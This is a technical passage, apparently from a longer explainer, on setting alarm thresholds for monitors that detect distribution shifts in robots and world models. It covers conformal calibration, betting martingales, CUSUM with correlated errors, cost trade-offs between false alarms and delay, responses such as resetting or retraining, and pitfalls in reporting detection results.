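The 5% is an average over calibration sets. Another calibration set would give a different threshold and a different true rate (*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, 2021). The true rates follow a Beta distribution with variance *α*(1 − *α*)/(*n* + 2), where *α* is the intended rate and *n* is the number of calibration episodes (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). For 99 episodes and an intended rate of 5%, the standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points. About 90% of calibration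 sets give a true rate between about 2% and 9%, and 44% of all sets give a rate above 5%.

An unlucky calibration set can therefore produce far more false alarms than the engineer intended. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the tail of the same distribution to measure how often this happens. A cautious engineer could choose the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th. This lowers the average false alarm rate to 2%, and only about 4% of calibration sets give a rate above 5%, but the higher threshold slows detection.

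Keeping false alarms rare takes many recordings of normal operation. A false alarm rate of 0.1% per episode needs at least 999 episodes, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest score among them. The true rate then varies between sets of recordings with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, as large as the target rate. The monitor in the previous section took 10 readings a second and was allowed one false alarm a day. If an episode lasts 100 seconds, there are 864 episodes in a day, so the engineer needs at least 863 normal ones, or almost a full day of recordings. Assuming a distribution for the errors lets the engineer calculate a threshold for one false alarm a year from far less data, but the threshold achieves that rate only if the distribution is accurate for errors too rare to appear in the recordings.

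The size of the test set also limits how low a false-alarm rate an engineer can confirm. If the true rate per episode is *p*, the chance of no alarm in *N* independent episodes is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*. An engineer who sees no alarm in 300 test episodes can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 episodes without an alarm.

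### Betting against normal operation

A false-alarm rate of 5% per episode makes at least one false alarm almost certain within 100 episodes. A test martingale instead limits the chance of any false alarm, however long the monitor runs. It works like the fair game behind CUSUM's guarantee, except that there is only one gambler, who starts with one euro and is never given more.

The gambler bets on p-values. The p-value of a new score is the share of scores at least as high as it, counting the reference scores from normal operation and the new score itself. If a new score is higher than all 99 reference scores, its p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) explains that the p-values of exchangeable data are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, provided that each new score joins the reference for the next. The gambler bets that small ones will be more common than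 that. One suitable bet multiplies the stake by:

0.5 × *p*^(−0.5)

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. This bet is fair because the multiplier averages 1 over evenly spread p-values, which is the condition given in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017).

Three p-values of 0.01 in a row multiply the stake by 125, which triggers an alarm if the alarm level is 100. By Ville's inequality, the probability that normal data ever reach that level is at most 1%. If gamblers each started with one euro and more than 1% of them reached 100 euros and stopped, the average across all gamblers would exceed one euro, which is impossible in a fair game.

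Bets of this form are called power martingales, and the gambler makes money from them only when small p-values are common. If a weak actuator made the errors smaller, the p-values would be large and the gambler would lose money. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012) proposes learning the betting function from earlier p-values instead. Power martingales worked satisfactorily on one of the paper's two real datasets, but the other needed the more flexible learned bets.

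A fair bet can also respond slowly when the shift comes late. In normal operation, the logarithm of the stake falls by about 0.19 per step on average, because this bet has many small losses and only rare large wins. After 1,000 normal steps, the logarithm is typically about −193. If a shift then makes every p-value 0.01, the alarm takes about 123 steps instead of three.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) measured the same effect in an existing martingale monitor, whose median delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal samples. To reduce this delay, the paper divides the first euro among many gamblers who start at different times and keep their share in cash until then. The gambler who starts just after the shift has lost nothing, so the monitor only has to make up for that gambler's small share. After *t* normal steps, this takes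 roughly log *t* units of evidence. For 1,000 steps that is 6.9 units, or four to five more p-values of 0.01. In experiments on synthetic data and images, when the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal samples, the new monitor detected it two to five times as fast as earlier martingales.

Liu and colleagues also prove that some growth with log *t* is unavoidable for any monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. CUSUM has no such growth because its average run length allows an eventual false alarm. The software package in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) includes a power martingale and a version that restarts its bets to catch later changes.

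### Reusing the same reference scores

Adding every new score to the reference keeps the bets fair, but scores from after a shift then enter the reference and make later ones look ordinary. If the shift began before monitoring did, all the scores come from the shifted system, and the monitor can miss the shift. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) tested 50 such martingales on a classification problem in which the mix of classes changed. Few of them detected a shift that cut accuracy by more than ten percent, even when monitoring had started before the shift.

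A fixed reference avoids both problems but makes the bets slightly unfair. If the reference scores happen to be low, normal scores will keep producing small p-values, and the gambler will profit even though nothing has shifted. The monitor that Liu and colleagues improved on corrects for this by charging a fee for each bet, based on how far the reference could plausibly be from the true distribution. A normal score should on average exceed half of the reference scores. With 1,000 reference scores and the simplest 95% confidence band, the gambler makes money only if new scores on average exceed more than 54.3% or fewer than 45.7% of the reference scores. With 99 reference scores, the limits are about 64% and 36%, and the monitor can't detect shifts that stay between them.

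*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) avoids the fee by calculating the exact probability of each rank for the next score from the ranks so far. Suppose three of the first ten normal scores exceed all 99 reference scores. The highest reference score is then probably too low, and the chance that the next score exceeds it is (1 + 3)/(100 + 10), or 3.6%, up from 1% before the first score. Bets based on these probabilities are fair even though the reference never changes.

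### A martingale alarm for a taxiing aircraft

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) gave an early demonstration of a martingale alarm in robotics. Instead of prediction errors, the monitor uses a neural network that picks the newer of two images, one from earlier operation and one new. A score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.46 after each correct pick and by 0.54 after each wrong one. Without a shift, the network is right half the time, so the expected score stays the same. The alarm goes off when the score passes 100, and 13 correct picks in a row are enough to trigger it.

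They tested the monitor on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. Each taxiing run produced about 30 images, but the monitor used only one because images from the same run are correlated. As daylight faded into night, the monitor raised an alarm after 14.45 runs on average and missed none of 100 shifts. A conformal martingale took 161.18 runs on average and missed 34 shifts. A version of the martingale that used features from a pretrained network took 37.44 runs and missed one shift.

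When the researchers tilted the camera instead, their monitor needed 21.8 runs on average to detect the shift and again missed none of 100 shifts. In 300 trials without a shift, it raised two false alarms, a rate of 0.67%, which is consistent with the guaranteed limit of 1%. They also tested it on a real robot that practised docking while they gradually covered the visual target with white strips. The monitor raised the alarm at the 21st attempt, before the robot first failed at the 30th.

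These delays are measured in whole runs, so the method suits slow changes across many runs and can't stop an aircraft that is about to leave the runway. Later martingale monitors are designed to provide more information about the shift itself. *WATCH* (2025) adapts to mild changes in a model's inputs and raises alarms only for harmful ones, and *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) also presents a method for identifying the kind of shift.

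### Correlated errors

Correlation between successive errors makes a bet unfair. Suppose each error is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise. After an error with a p-value of 0.01, the next error will probably be large too, and the bet 0.5 × *p*^(−0.5) will multiply the stake by more than four on average, whereas a fair bet would multiply it by one. A single burst of noise can then take the stake past 100, so the 1% limit no longer holds.

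The same correlation affects CUSUM through the long-run variance, which is the variance of a long sum of errors divided by its length. For a correlation of *ρ* between neighbouring errors that fades geometrically, *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) gives the increase over independent errors as:

(1 + *ρ*)/(1 − *ρ*)

For *ρ* = 0.9 the factor is 19. In normal operation, the chance that CUSUM's running sum reaches *h* depends roughly on *h* divided by this variance, so the threshold must also rise about 19-fold. In the example with one false alarm a day, it rises from 13.7 to about 260, and the delay for a shift of one standard deviation rises from 27 steps to about 520, or 52 seconds. If the threshold stayed at 13.7, a false alarm would typically come within a few hundred steps. *Detecting A Single Change-point* recommends raising the threshold only by the square root of the factor, but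 its threshold applies to a standardised difference between two averages of a finished recording, not a running sum.

Most of the extra delay arises because correlated errors carry less information about a shift, so a better rule can't remove it. An engineer who knows the correlation can subtract 0.9 times the previous error from each new one, which leaves independent noise with a variance of 0.19. But this also shrinks a lasting shift of 1 to 0.1 after its first step, and the KL divergence is then only 0.026 per step instead of 0.5. CUSUM still needs about 420 steps to detect the shift. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) reports numerical studies in which a CUSUM designed for this kind of correlation came close to the best possible delay.

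The engineer has to estimate the noise level carefully. A common shortcut estimates the variance from the differences between neighbouring readings, but when the correlation *ρ* between those readings is 0.9, the differences are small and the resulting estimate is only a tenth of the true variance. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) compares estimating the long-run variance with raising the threshold. With 100 sensors and a mild correlation of 0.25, the two approaches gave similar false-alarm rates and delays.

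Another remedy is to cut a long recording into blocks and keep one score per block. With *ρ* = 0.9, the correlation falls below 1% after about 45 steps, so blocks of several hundred steps are nearly independent. The highest score in each block can then be used to set a threshold, as with episodes. A martingale can also place one bet per block, but it can then be updated only when a block ends.

### Errors that change during an episode

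Errors also vary with the phase of the task, as they did when the robot arm picked up the ball. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in rewards. They recorded 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each in HalfCheetah, a simulation of a running animal. The rewards stayed correlated for hundreds of steps, and their variance changed throughout the episode. In a pendulum-balancing task, the variance was up to 100,000 times as large at some steps as at others.

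A threshold based on the highest score of each episode still gives the intended false-alarm rate under these conditions, but it reduces sensitivity because the noisiest phase determines the threshold for all the others. A separate baseline for each timestep solves this problem. The engineer calculates the mean and standard deviation of the error at each timestep across many normal episodes. The monitor then subtracts the mean for the current step from each new error and divides by the standard deviation. The threshold should be set on different episodes from those used for the baseline, whose errors fit the baseline too well. The method works only if the episodes follow the same timetable. If one pick-up takes longer than another, the engineer has to match the phases of the task instead of the step numbers.

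Greenberg and Mannor set their thresholds by resampling whole episodes, which preserves the correlations and changes inside each one. They draw episodes at random from the normal recordings, join them into a series (30 or 50 episodes in their experiments) and run the complete alarm rule on it. They repeat this many times and choose the threshold at which the rule raises an alarm on 5% of the series. On new normal data from three simulated tasks, the false-alarm rate stayed close to 5% for every rule they tried, including CUSUM.

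Even with its false alarms controlled, CUSUM often missed increases in the penalty for movement that the paper's own tests, which give less weight to noisy steps, always found. In some HalfCheetah experiments, CUSUM did better with the first 100 steps than with ten full episodes, because the later steps added more noise than evidence.

Resampling also can't replace missing recordings. If a rule restarts with every episode, a 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm over 50 episodes means that only about one normal episode in 1,000 may cause an alarm. The engineer still needs around 1,000 normal episodes to estimate the threshold that meets this limit.

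### Hong's result with CUSUM

In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Zhe Hong reports that CUSUM had a false-positive rate above 95% on a world model's prediction errors. Hong concludes that CUSUM and Page–Hinkley are fundamentally unsuited to such errors because both assume stationary noise.

The high rate is plausible but hard to interpret without the threshold, which Hong doesn't give. His episodes have 1,000 steps, and the first 300 serve as the baseline. If the rate is the share of episodes with a false alarm, and false alarms are equally likely at each of the remaining 700 steps, a rate of 95% corresponds to an average run length of about 234 steps. A CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation has roughly that run length on independent errors if its threshold *h* is about 3.6. With correlated errors, even a threshold of 13.7 could produce a similar rate.

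Estimating the baseline from the start of each episode makes the problem worse. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.9, 300 of them determine the mean only as well as 16 independent errors would, so the estimate is typically off by a quarter of a standard deviation. If the errors later rise by more than half a standard deviation as a normal part of the task, the sum grows steadily and eventually triggers a false alarm.

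Hong's result is therefore a good argument against using CUSUM with a poorly matched baseline and threshold, but it doesn't show that the method is unsuitable. Greenberg and Mannor kept CUSUM's false alarms near 5% on data with the same difficulties, though they monitored rewards, not prediction errors. Their results support the weaker criticism that plain CUSUM may detect shifts poorly once its threshold is high enough to limit false alarms. Hong's preferred detectors also had false-positive rates of 12% to 44% on one of his four tasks.

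Change-detection theory doesn't require stationary noise. Tartakovsky (2015), in *On Asymptotic Optimality in Sequential Changepoint Detection*, studies Shiryaev's rule, which raises an alarm when the probability that a change has happened passes a limit. He proves that for many kinds of correlated, nonstationary data, the rule's delay approaches the shortest possible as the permitted false-alarm probability shrinks. The rule must use the probability of each reading given all earlier ones, both with and without the change. A good probabilistic model can supply the probabilities for normal operation, but the engineer still has to assume what the fault would look like.

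### Differences between sessions

Episodes recorded on the same day share lighting, battery and camera position. If these differ the next day, the new episodes are not exchangeable with the old ones, and a threshold set on the first day may produce too many false alarms or too few.

*KAISEN* (2026) tested a CUSUM for monitoring the fairness of a model that predicts patients' risks, with 16 runs on each of three cohorts. At one threshold, all 27 false alarms came from 5 runs on a single cohort. About 10% of all runs had a false alarm, but the rate was 31% in that cohort and zero in the other two. Seven of the eight missed shifts were in one of the cohorts with no false alarms. The paper recommends calibrating on the population where the monitor will be used, and recalibrating when that population changes.

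For a robot, collecting new reference data at the start of each session, as ACTUS does, reduces this problem. To estimate the false-alarm rate in future sessions, the engineer should hold out whole sessions. Splitting the episodes at random would put episodes from the same session in both the calibration set and the test set, so the test would not measure the false-alarm rate in new sessions.

A more cautious method keeps only the highest score from each session. The conformal rule then limits the chance of any false alarm in a new session, but its sample size is the number of sessions, not episodes. A 5% limit needs at least 19 sessions. With three sessions, the lowest possible limit is 25%, even if each contains thousands of episodes.

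## Choosing between fewer false alarms and faster detection

Raising the threshold is worthwhile only while the false alarms it prevents would do more harm than the delay it adds. An engineer who can measure both harms in the same unit can calculate the best threshold.

### The cheapest threshold for CUSUM

Let c_f be the cost of a false alarm, c_d the cost of each step during which a shift goes undetected, *r* the chance that a shift begins at any given step, and *I* the evidence per step after a shift, which is the KL divergence. With threshold *h*, CUSUM raises at most about one false alarm every *e*ʰ steps and needs about *h*/*I* steps to detect a shift. The average cost per step is therefore about:

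cost = c_f × *e*⁻ʰ + *r* × c_d × *h* / *I*

A small increase in *h* reduces the first term at a rate of c_f × *e*⁻ʰ and increases the second at a rate of *r* × c_d / *I*. The cost is lowest where the two rates are equal:

*e*ʰ = c_f × *I* / (*r* × c_d)

Suppose a false alarm costs 600 euros, each step before a shift is detected costs 5 euros, and the chance of a shift beginning at any step is one in a million. For a shift of one standard deviation, *I* is 0.5. Then *e*ʰ is 60 million, *h* is about 17.9 and the delay is about 36 steps. At 10 readings a second, the monitor detects a shift in about 3.6 seconds and raises a false alarm about every 69 days.

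The threshold can also be expressed as odds. Before any evidence, the odds that a shift began at a particular step are one to a million. Evidence of 17.9 units multiplies them by 60 million, to 60 to 1 in favour of a shift. Shiryaev's rule uses these odds directly. As Xie and colleagues describe it, the rule first adjusts the odds for the chance that a shift has just begun, then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the new reading. If the odds are even and the reading supplies one unit of evidence, they rise to 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%. When *r* is known and constant and the readings are independent, no other rule has a shorter mean delay for the same probability of a false alarm.

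*r* is usually a guess, and guessing too low is safer than guessing too high. At the best threshold, each shift costs about 179 euros in delay and 10 euros in false alarms, or 189 in total. If the engineer underestimates *r* by a factor of ten, *h* is 2.3 too high and the total rises to 203 euros. Overestimating *r* by the same factor raises the total to 256 euros, because false alarms become ten times as common.

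By the same figures, a shift costs 5 euros per step until somebody notices it. If an operator would notice within 38 steps without the monitor, the monitor costs more than it saves.

The formula is an approximation. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) explains that engineers use bounds because the exact relation between threshold, false alarms and delay involves numerically intractable integral equations. For a shift of one standard deviation, the true average run length is about six times *e*ʰ, so the best threshold is nearer 16 and the delay nearer 32 steps. For the correlated errors of a learned model, the engineer should replace both terms with false-alarm rates and delays measured on recordings, then choose the threshold with the lowest total.

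### When delay becomes more expensive

A constant penalty for each step that a change goes undetected suits a machine that wastes material at a steady rate, but not a quadcopter that tips further at every step until it crashes. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes a penalty that grows exponentially with the delay, and Vincent Poor's modified CUSUM, which minimises the worst-case average of this penalty for a given average run length. A penalty can also level off, for example once a fault has ruined a whole batch and further delay does little harm.

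The damage from slow detection may also depend on the time of day. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) studied attacks on the pressure sensors of a water network, where an undetected attack does more damage when demand is high. It added the loss from a day's false alarms to the damage from an attack that begins at the worst possible hour. The best delay was five hours when each false alarm counted as 7 units of loss, and six hours when it counted as 8.

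They then let the threshold change during the day, at a cost of 10 units per change. The best plan allowed a delay of 23 hours in the morning, which amounts to no monitoring, but only one hour around midday and three hours later. The total cost fell from 182 to 139 units. A quadcopter could similarly use a lower threshold over a crowd than over an empty field. If each step of delay were ten times as harmful over the crowd, CUSUM's best threshold would fall by 2.3 and the delay by about five steps.

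### When shifts are rare

Suppose a shift occurs in one episode in 1,000, and the monitor detects 90% of shifts and raises a false alarm in 5% of normal episodes. In a million episodes, it raises 900 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, so only about one alarm in 57 is real. An operator who checks the alarms will soon learn to ignore them. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

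The monitor is still worth having if each correct alarm saves more than 55 times the cost of a false one. Otherwise, 5% is the wrong operating point for a shift this rare. CUSUM's cost formula raises the threshold when shifts are rarer. At the best threshold, there are c_f × *I* / c_d real shifts for every false alarm, regardless of *r*. This ratio is 60 in the example and would stay the same if shifts became a thousand times rarer, but the delay would rise from 36 steps to 50.

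### How the response changes the threshold

How much harm a false alarm does depends mainly on how the machine responds. Stopping is simple for a robot on wheels, but someone may have to inspect and restart it. If the machine switches to a simpler controller that can cope with the fault, it loses only some speed or precision until the learned policy takes over again. Ignoring one suspect sensor does even less harm if the others supply the same information. Retraining usually does the most harm, because the machine may perform badly while it learns.

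The table uses invented costs for these responses and keeps the other values from the CUSUM example.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm (euros) | Best *h* | Delay (steps) | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore one sensor briefly | 6 | 13.3 | 27 | 17 hours |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | 60 | 15.6 | 31 | 7 days |
| Stop and restart | 600 | 17.9 | 36 | 69 days |
| Retrain | 6,000 | 20.2 | 40 | 1.9 years |

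A thousandfold difference in the penalty for a false alarm changes the delay by only 13 steps. But for a faint shift that moves the mean by 0.1 standard deviations, each tenfold difference in the penalty changes the delay by about 460 steps, or 46 seconds.

An engineer can also combine responses. The monitor might switch to the simpler controller when the sum reaches 15.6 and stop the machine only if the sum reaches 17.9, about five steps later.

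### When stopping costs more than it saves

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculated whether a robot arm should stop and start again after an alarm. It tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. On simulated object-handling tasks, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 14% of episodes and π0.5 in 11%. Every failure was a timeout after 220 steps.

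In their cost model, a reset costs 1 unit and the time for a typical successful episode costs 0.1. A failed episode ends in a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the remaining time. For OpenVLA-OFT, this is worth at most 0.23 units. A false alarm interrupts an episode that would have succeeded, and costs a reset and a new attempt, about 1.24 units in all. The false-alarm rate at which the monitor breaks even is:

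*f** = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × *d* × *S* / *F*

Here *p* is the share of episodes that fail, *d* the share of failures the monitor detects, *S* the saving from each detection and *F* the loss from each false alarm. An ideal detector recognises every failure at the first step, so *d* is 1 and *S* is 0.23. With *p* at 0.137 and *F* at 1.24, it breaks even at a false-alarm rate of about 3%. The published break-even range is 2.8–3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0–2.4% for π0.5, depending on when the false alarms occur.

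Real monitors did much worse than the ideal one. One raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress. On OpenVLA-OFT it detected 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133, which reduced the saving to 0.09 units and the break-even rate to 1.0%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had chosen its threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the actual rate was 7.25%. The monitor raised the cost of each completed task by about 28% compared with never intervening. A rule that used no sensors and stopped any episode still running at step 168 came close to breaking even.

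When thresholds were chosen by minimising the cost directly, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response produced no alarms on the test episodes. The setting with the lowest cost can therefore be one that never raises an alarm.

The limit of about 3% applies only to similar losses and failure rates. If a typical successful episode were worth half a reset instead of a tenth, the limit would be roughly 10%. If each failure also caused damage worth 10 resets, and an immediate stop prevented it, the ideal detector would be worth using even with false alarms in more than half of the successful episodes. A higher failure rate also makes monitoring more useful. When noise in the commands made OpenVLA-OFT fail in 34% of episodes, one monitor did reduce the overall loss slightly.

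The cost model deals with failed episodes rather than distribution shifts, and it assumes that a new attempt has the same chance of success as any other. After a lasting shift, such as a weakened motor, a reset doesn't undo the change, and later attempts may fail too. Detecting the shift once could then prevent many wasted episodes, a benefit the cost model omits. The monitors in the study also did not use a world model's prediction errors, though the break-even formula applies to any alarm.

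### Recovering instead of resetting

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tried responding to alarms with a scripted manoeuvre of 20 to 30 steps instead of a reset. The arm pauses, sometimes lowers and releases the object, then draws back before the policy continues. The added penalty for acting on alarms was 3.1 to 13.4 times lower than with a reset. Even so, no monitor clearly did better than taking no action in the two main tests.

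Late alarms are one reason. To find out how long a failing episode could still be saved, the researchers stored the simulator's complete state every 8 or 10 steps, then restarted from each stored state several times with and without the manoeuvre. They counted a state as recoverable if a cautious estimate of its chance of success was at least 50%. Of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures, 14 had a recoverable state if the policy continued and 33 if the arm used the manoeuvre. With the manoeuvre, the last recoverable state typically came at step 64, but the progress monitor's alarm came at step 133 on average.

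The manoeuvre did not always help. In the test with a 34% failure rate, 50 of 51 failures had a recoverable state when the policy continued, but only 43 did when the manoeuvre was used. Engineers therefore have to test the response as well as the monitor.

### Ignoring a faulty sensor

A system can respond at every step if the response has little downside. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian surprise to decide which sensors a simulated car should trust. At each step, the world model estimates the latent state from different subsets of the sensors and calculates the surprise for each estimate. The policy acts on the estimate with the lowest surprise. During training, the researchers switch sensors off at random so that a missing sensor does not itself cause surprise.

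Five sensors have 31 possible subsets. A quicker search performed about as well as checking all 31, and its computation grows only slightly faster than the number of sensors. In CARLA, a city-driving simulator, the method kept rewards high as more sensors failed, and it performed about as well under random image noise as an agent trained on such noise.

With only one camera, the choice is whether to use the image at all. The world model reconstructs the image without any history. If the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above its normal average, the method tries to remove the noise and checks again. If the error is still too high, the policy ignores the image and acts on the state that the world model predicted. On a four-lane road, this method scored higher than the alternatives for every type of noise in the comparison. The predictions drift over time, so they can't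 replace the camera for long.

A false alarm here does little harm, perhaps discarding one good image. The greater risk is that high surprise may come from a real change in the world rather than a sensor fault. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the camera that shows the pedestrian may be the most surprising, and the rule could discard it. A weakened motor causes a similar problem, since every working sensor then disagrees with the prediction and the least surprising subset may be the one that shows the fault least. In all the multi-sensor tests, the disturbances were in the sensors and at least one sensor was unaffected, so they don't measure how often the rule would discard a correct warning.

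### Retraining after an alarm

Domberg and Schildbach resume training when an alarm shows that DreamerV3's observation or reward error has passed their three-standard-deviation limit. The machine keeps operating while the world model and the policy train only on data from after the alarm, because older data may no longer describe the machine. Retraining ends when the prediction errors, the reward and DreamerV3's internal training measures have all settled.

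The simulated walking figure with a weakened joint recovered in fewer than 10,000 steps, or two minutes, though it still tripped occasionally. ANYmal, a four-legged robot, took longer in simulation. After the researchers cut the maximum speed of the motors in one hind leg to a third, its gait stabilised after about 5,000 steps, or four minutes, but the slowest successful run trained for 17,000 steps. In another run, the measures never settled and the system stopped training.

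The model car learned in simulation, then had to adapt to the real track. At first it drove too close to the walls and crashed, but its driving stabilised after about eight minutes. Full adaptation took around 40,000 steps, or 33 minutes at 20 steps a second. The car took about 10,000 more steps to adapt to the socks on its rear wheels, and it learned to drive slightly slower.

These times show why false alarms are a problem when the response is retraining. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, one would rise more than three standard deviations above the mean about once every 740 steps, or every 37 seconds on the car. False alarms are probably less frequent than that, because each error is an average over 15 predictions and neighbouring averages share some of them. But even one false alarm an hour would keep the car retraining for much of its time. A false alarm also makes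 the machine train without its older data, so it may lose the ability to handle conditions that haven't recurred since that data was collected.

Domberg and Schildbach warn that a reinforcement learning agent has to repeat a mistake several times before learning to avoid it, which rules out unrestricted retraining on many real machines. They suggest that an inspection robot in a factory might adapt only enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic. A rover on another planet has no mechanic, so the risk of further training is easier to justify.

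### Adapting without an alarm

A model can also correct its predictions continuously, without an alarm. *ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model that does this with three prediction networks whose weights stay fixed after training. Each network has a fast correction and a slow one, both based on its recent prediction errors. The fast correction's memory loses 20% of its content at every step, so the effect of a single disturbance soon fades. The slow correction's memory has no such decay and accumulates errors that persist. The model also gives more weight to whichever network suits the new conditions.

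Zhang and colleagues compared ε-WM with ten other models on five simulated datasets of robots whose loads, joints or motors changed. Each model saw 64 steps and then predicted the next 40 without new observations. On each dataset, ε-WM's average error was 16–34% lower than the strongest competitor's. In the first four steps after a change, its error fell by 59%, compared with 49% for the strongest competitors. On recordings of real aircraft with engine or control-surface faults, its error was at least 13% lower than any other model's.

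One competitor, MBCD, detects changes and then switches to another model. Its error was about twice that of ε-WM on three datasets, and on the other two, one of its five training runs diverged. These results are weak evidence against alarms in general, because MBCD also did worse on the first three datasets than an ordinary network that doesn't adapt.

Correcting predictions without an alarm still involves a trade-off between speed and stability. A fast correction also follows gusts and noise, while a slow one leaves the predictions wrong for longer after a real change. ε-WM reduces this conflict by combining a fast and a slow correction. On three datasets, its slow memory moved 1.4 to 1.9 times as far in the four steps after a lasting change as in the four steps before it, but no further than usual after a brief disturbance. Small errors in normal operation can still cause unnecessary corrections.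 ACTUS also made unnecessary corrections when it corrected commands without waiting for an alarm.

Better predictions should lead to better control. In a simulated running task with failed joints, a planner earned more reward with ε-WM than with any other model compared. Zhang and colleagues leave controlling real robots to future work.

Continuous adaptation also gives no warning that a part is failing. A machine might compensate for a worn motor until the motor breaks, and the corrected prediction error would stay low throughout. Because ε-WM's underlying networks never change, an engineer could run CUSUM on the networks' uncorrected errors and use the alarm only to call a mechanic. A false alarm would lead to an unnecessary inspection, but the machine would continue to adapt.

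## Testing a monitor before relying on it

To choose a threshold by its consequences, an engineer needs to know how often the monitor raises false alarms and how long it takes to detect a shift. Published figures for both are easy to misread because researchers count false alarms in different units and treat missed shifts differently.

### False alarms per step, per episode and per hour

At 20 steps a second, a monitor that raises a false alarm at 0.1% of normal steps does so 1.2 times a minute, or 72 times an hour. If *p* is the chance of a false alarm at each step, the chance of at least one in an episode of *n* steps is:

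1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In an episode of 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step gives a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The table lists the chance per episode for some other rates on the same machine.

| Normal steps with a false alarm | Episodes with at least one | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | almost all | 3,600 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 72 |
| 0.005% | 5% | 3.6 |
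| 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.07 (one every 14 hours) |

A false-positive rate is hard to interpret without its unit. On this machine, the KL bound's rate of 0.01 would mean 720 false alarms an hour if measured per step, but fewer than one an hour if measured per episode.

The conversions assume that alarms are independent, but correlated errors produce alarms in clusters. If each false alarm keeps the score above the threshold for ten steps, a rate of 0.1% of steps amounts to about seven separate alarms an hour, and only about 10% of episodes contain one. An engineer should therefore count separate alarms as well as the steps they cover.

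### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC does not depend on the order of the scores or on the alarm threshold. Suppose an engineer records one score at each of 100 steps after a shift. Fifty of the scores are higher than any normal score, and the other 50 are distributed like normal scores, so the AUROC is 0.75. If the 50 high scores come first, a monitor with a threshold just above the normal range raises an alarm at the first step after the shift. If they come last, it raises the alarm 50 steps later. The AUROC is 0.75 in both cases, and it would still be 0.75 if the threshold were so high that the monitor never raised an alarm.

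Many papers also report the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. To calculate it, researchers lower the threshold until 95% of shifted steps exceed it, then calculate the percentage of normal steps that also exceed it. Setting this threshold requires data from the shift, which an engineer doesn't have when setting up a monitor. The threshold is also usually far too low for practical use, because a single shifted step above the threshold is enough to raise an alarm.

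### Averages that ignore missed shifts

Suppose an engineer tests two monitors on ten shifts and watches each for 200 steps. Monitor A detects all ten shifts, each after 50 steps. Monitor B detects five, each after 10 steps, and misses the rest. If the engineer averages the delay over detected shifts only, B looks five times as fast as A, at 10 steps against 50. If each miss counts as 200 steps, B's average rises to 105 and A is clearly better.

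*Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines detection time for robot failures as an average over detected failures only. Its stated objective adds this average to the false-positive rate, so it does not penalise missed failures. The evaluation plan avoids this problem by also measuring the share of failures the monitor has detected by successive points in the episode, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

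Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, count each missed failure as the full length of the episode. Even then, a short detection time may simply reflect false alarms. Among the monitors they tested on the robot policy π0, one called Diff-DAgger was the fastest, with an average detection time of 16% of the episode. Its balanced accuracy was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. They also combine speed and false alarms in one score:

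½ × [(1 − average detection time) + share of successful episodes without an alarm]

Diff-DAgger scored 0.454 with a detection time of 0.163, which means it raised false alarms in about 93% of successful episodes. With ReAP, the paper's own monitor, detection took 40% of the episode on average, but the same calculation gives false alarms in only about 5% of successful episodes.

Counting a miss as the full test length makes the average delay depend on that length. If the engineer watched for 1,000 steps instead of 200, Monitor B's average would rise from 105 to 505 with no change to the monitor. The share of shifts detected by each of several deadlines is more informative. Monitor A detects none within 10 steps and all within 50, while Monitor B detects half within 10 and no more after that. B is therefore better for a machine that must react within 10 steps, and A for one that can wait for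 50.

### When the clock starts and stops

Detection delay should run from the start of the shift, even if the shift has no visible effect yet. Zollicoffer and colleagues measured it from the first visible sign of a change. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but it leaves out the time when a machine is faulty and nobody can tell. An engineer can report both delays. A gradual shift starts with the first small change.

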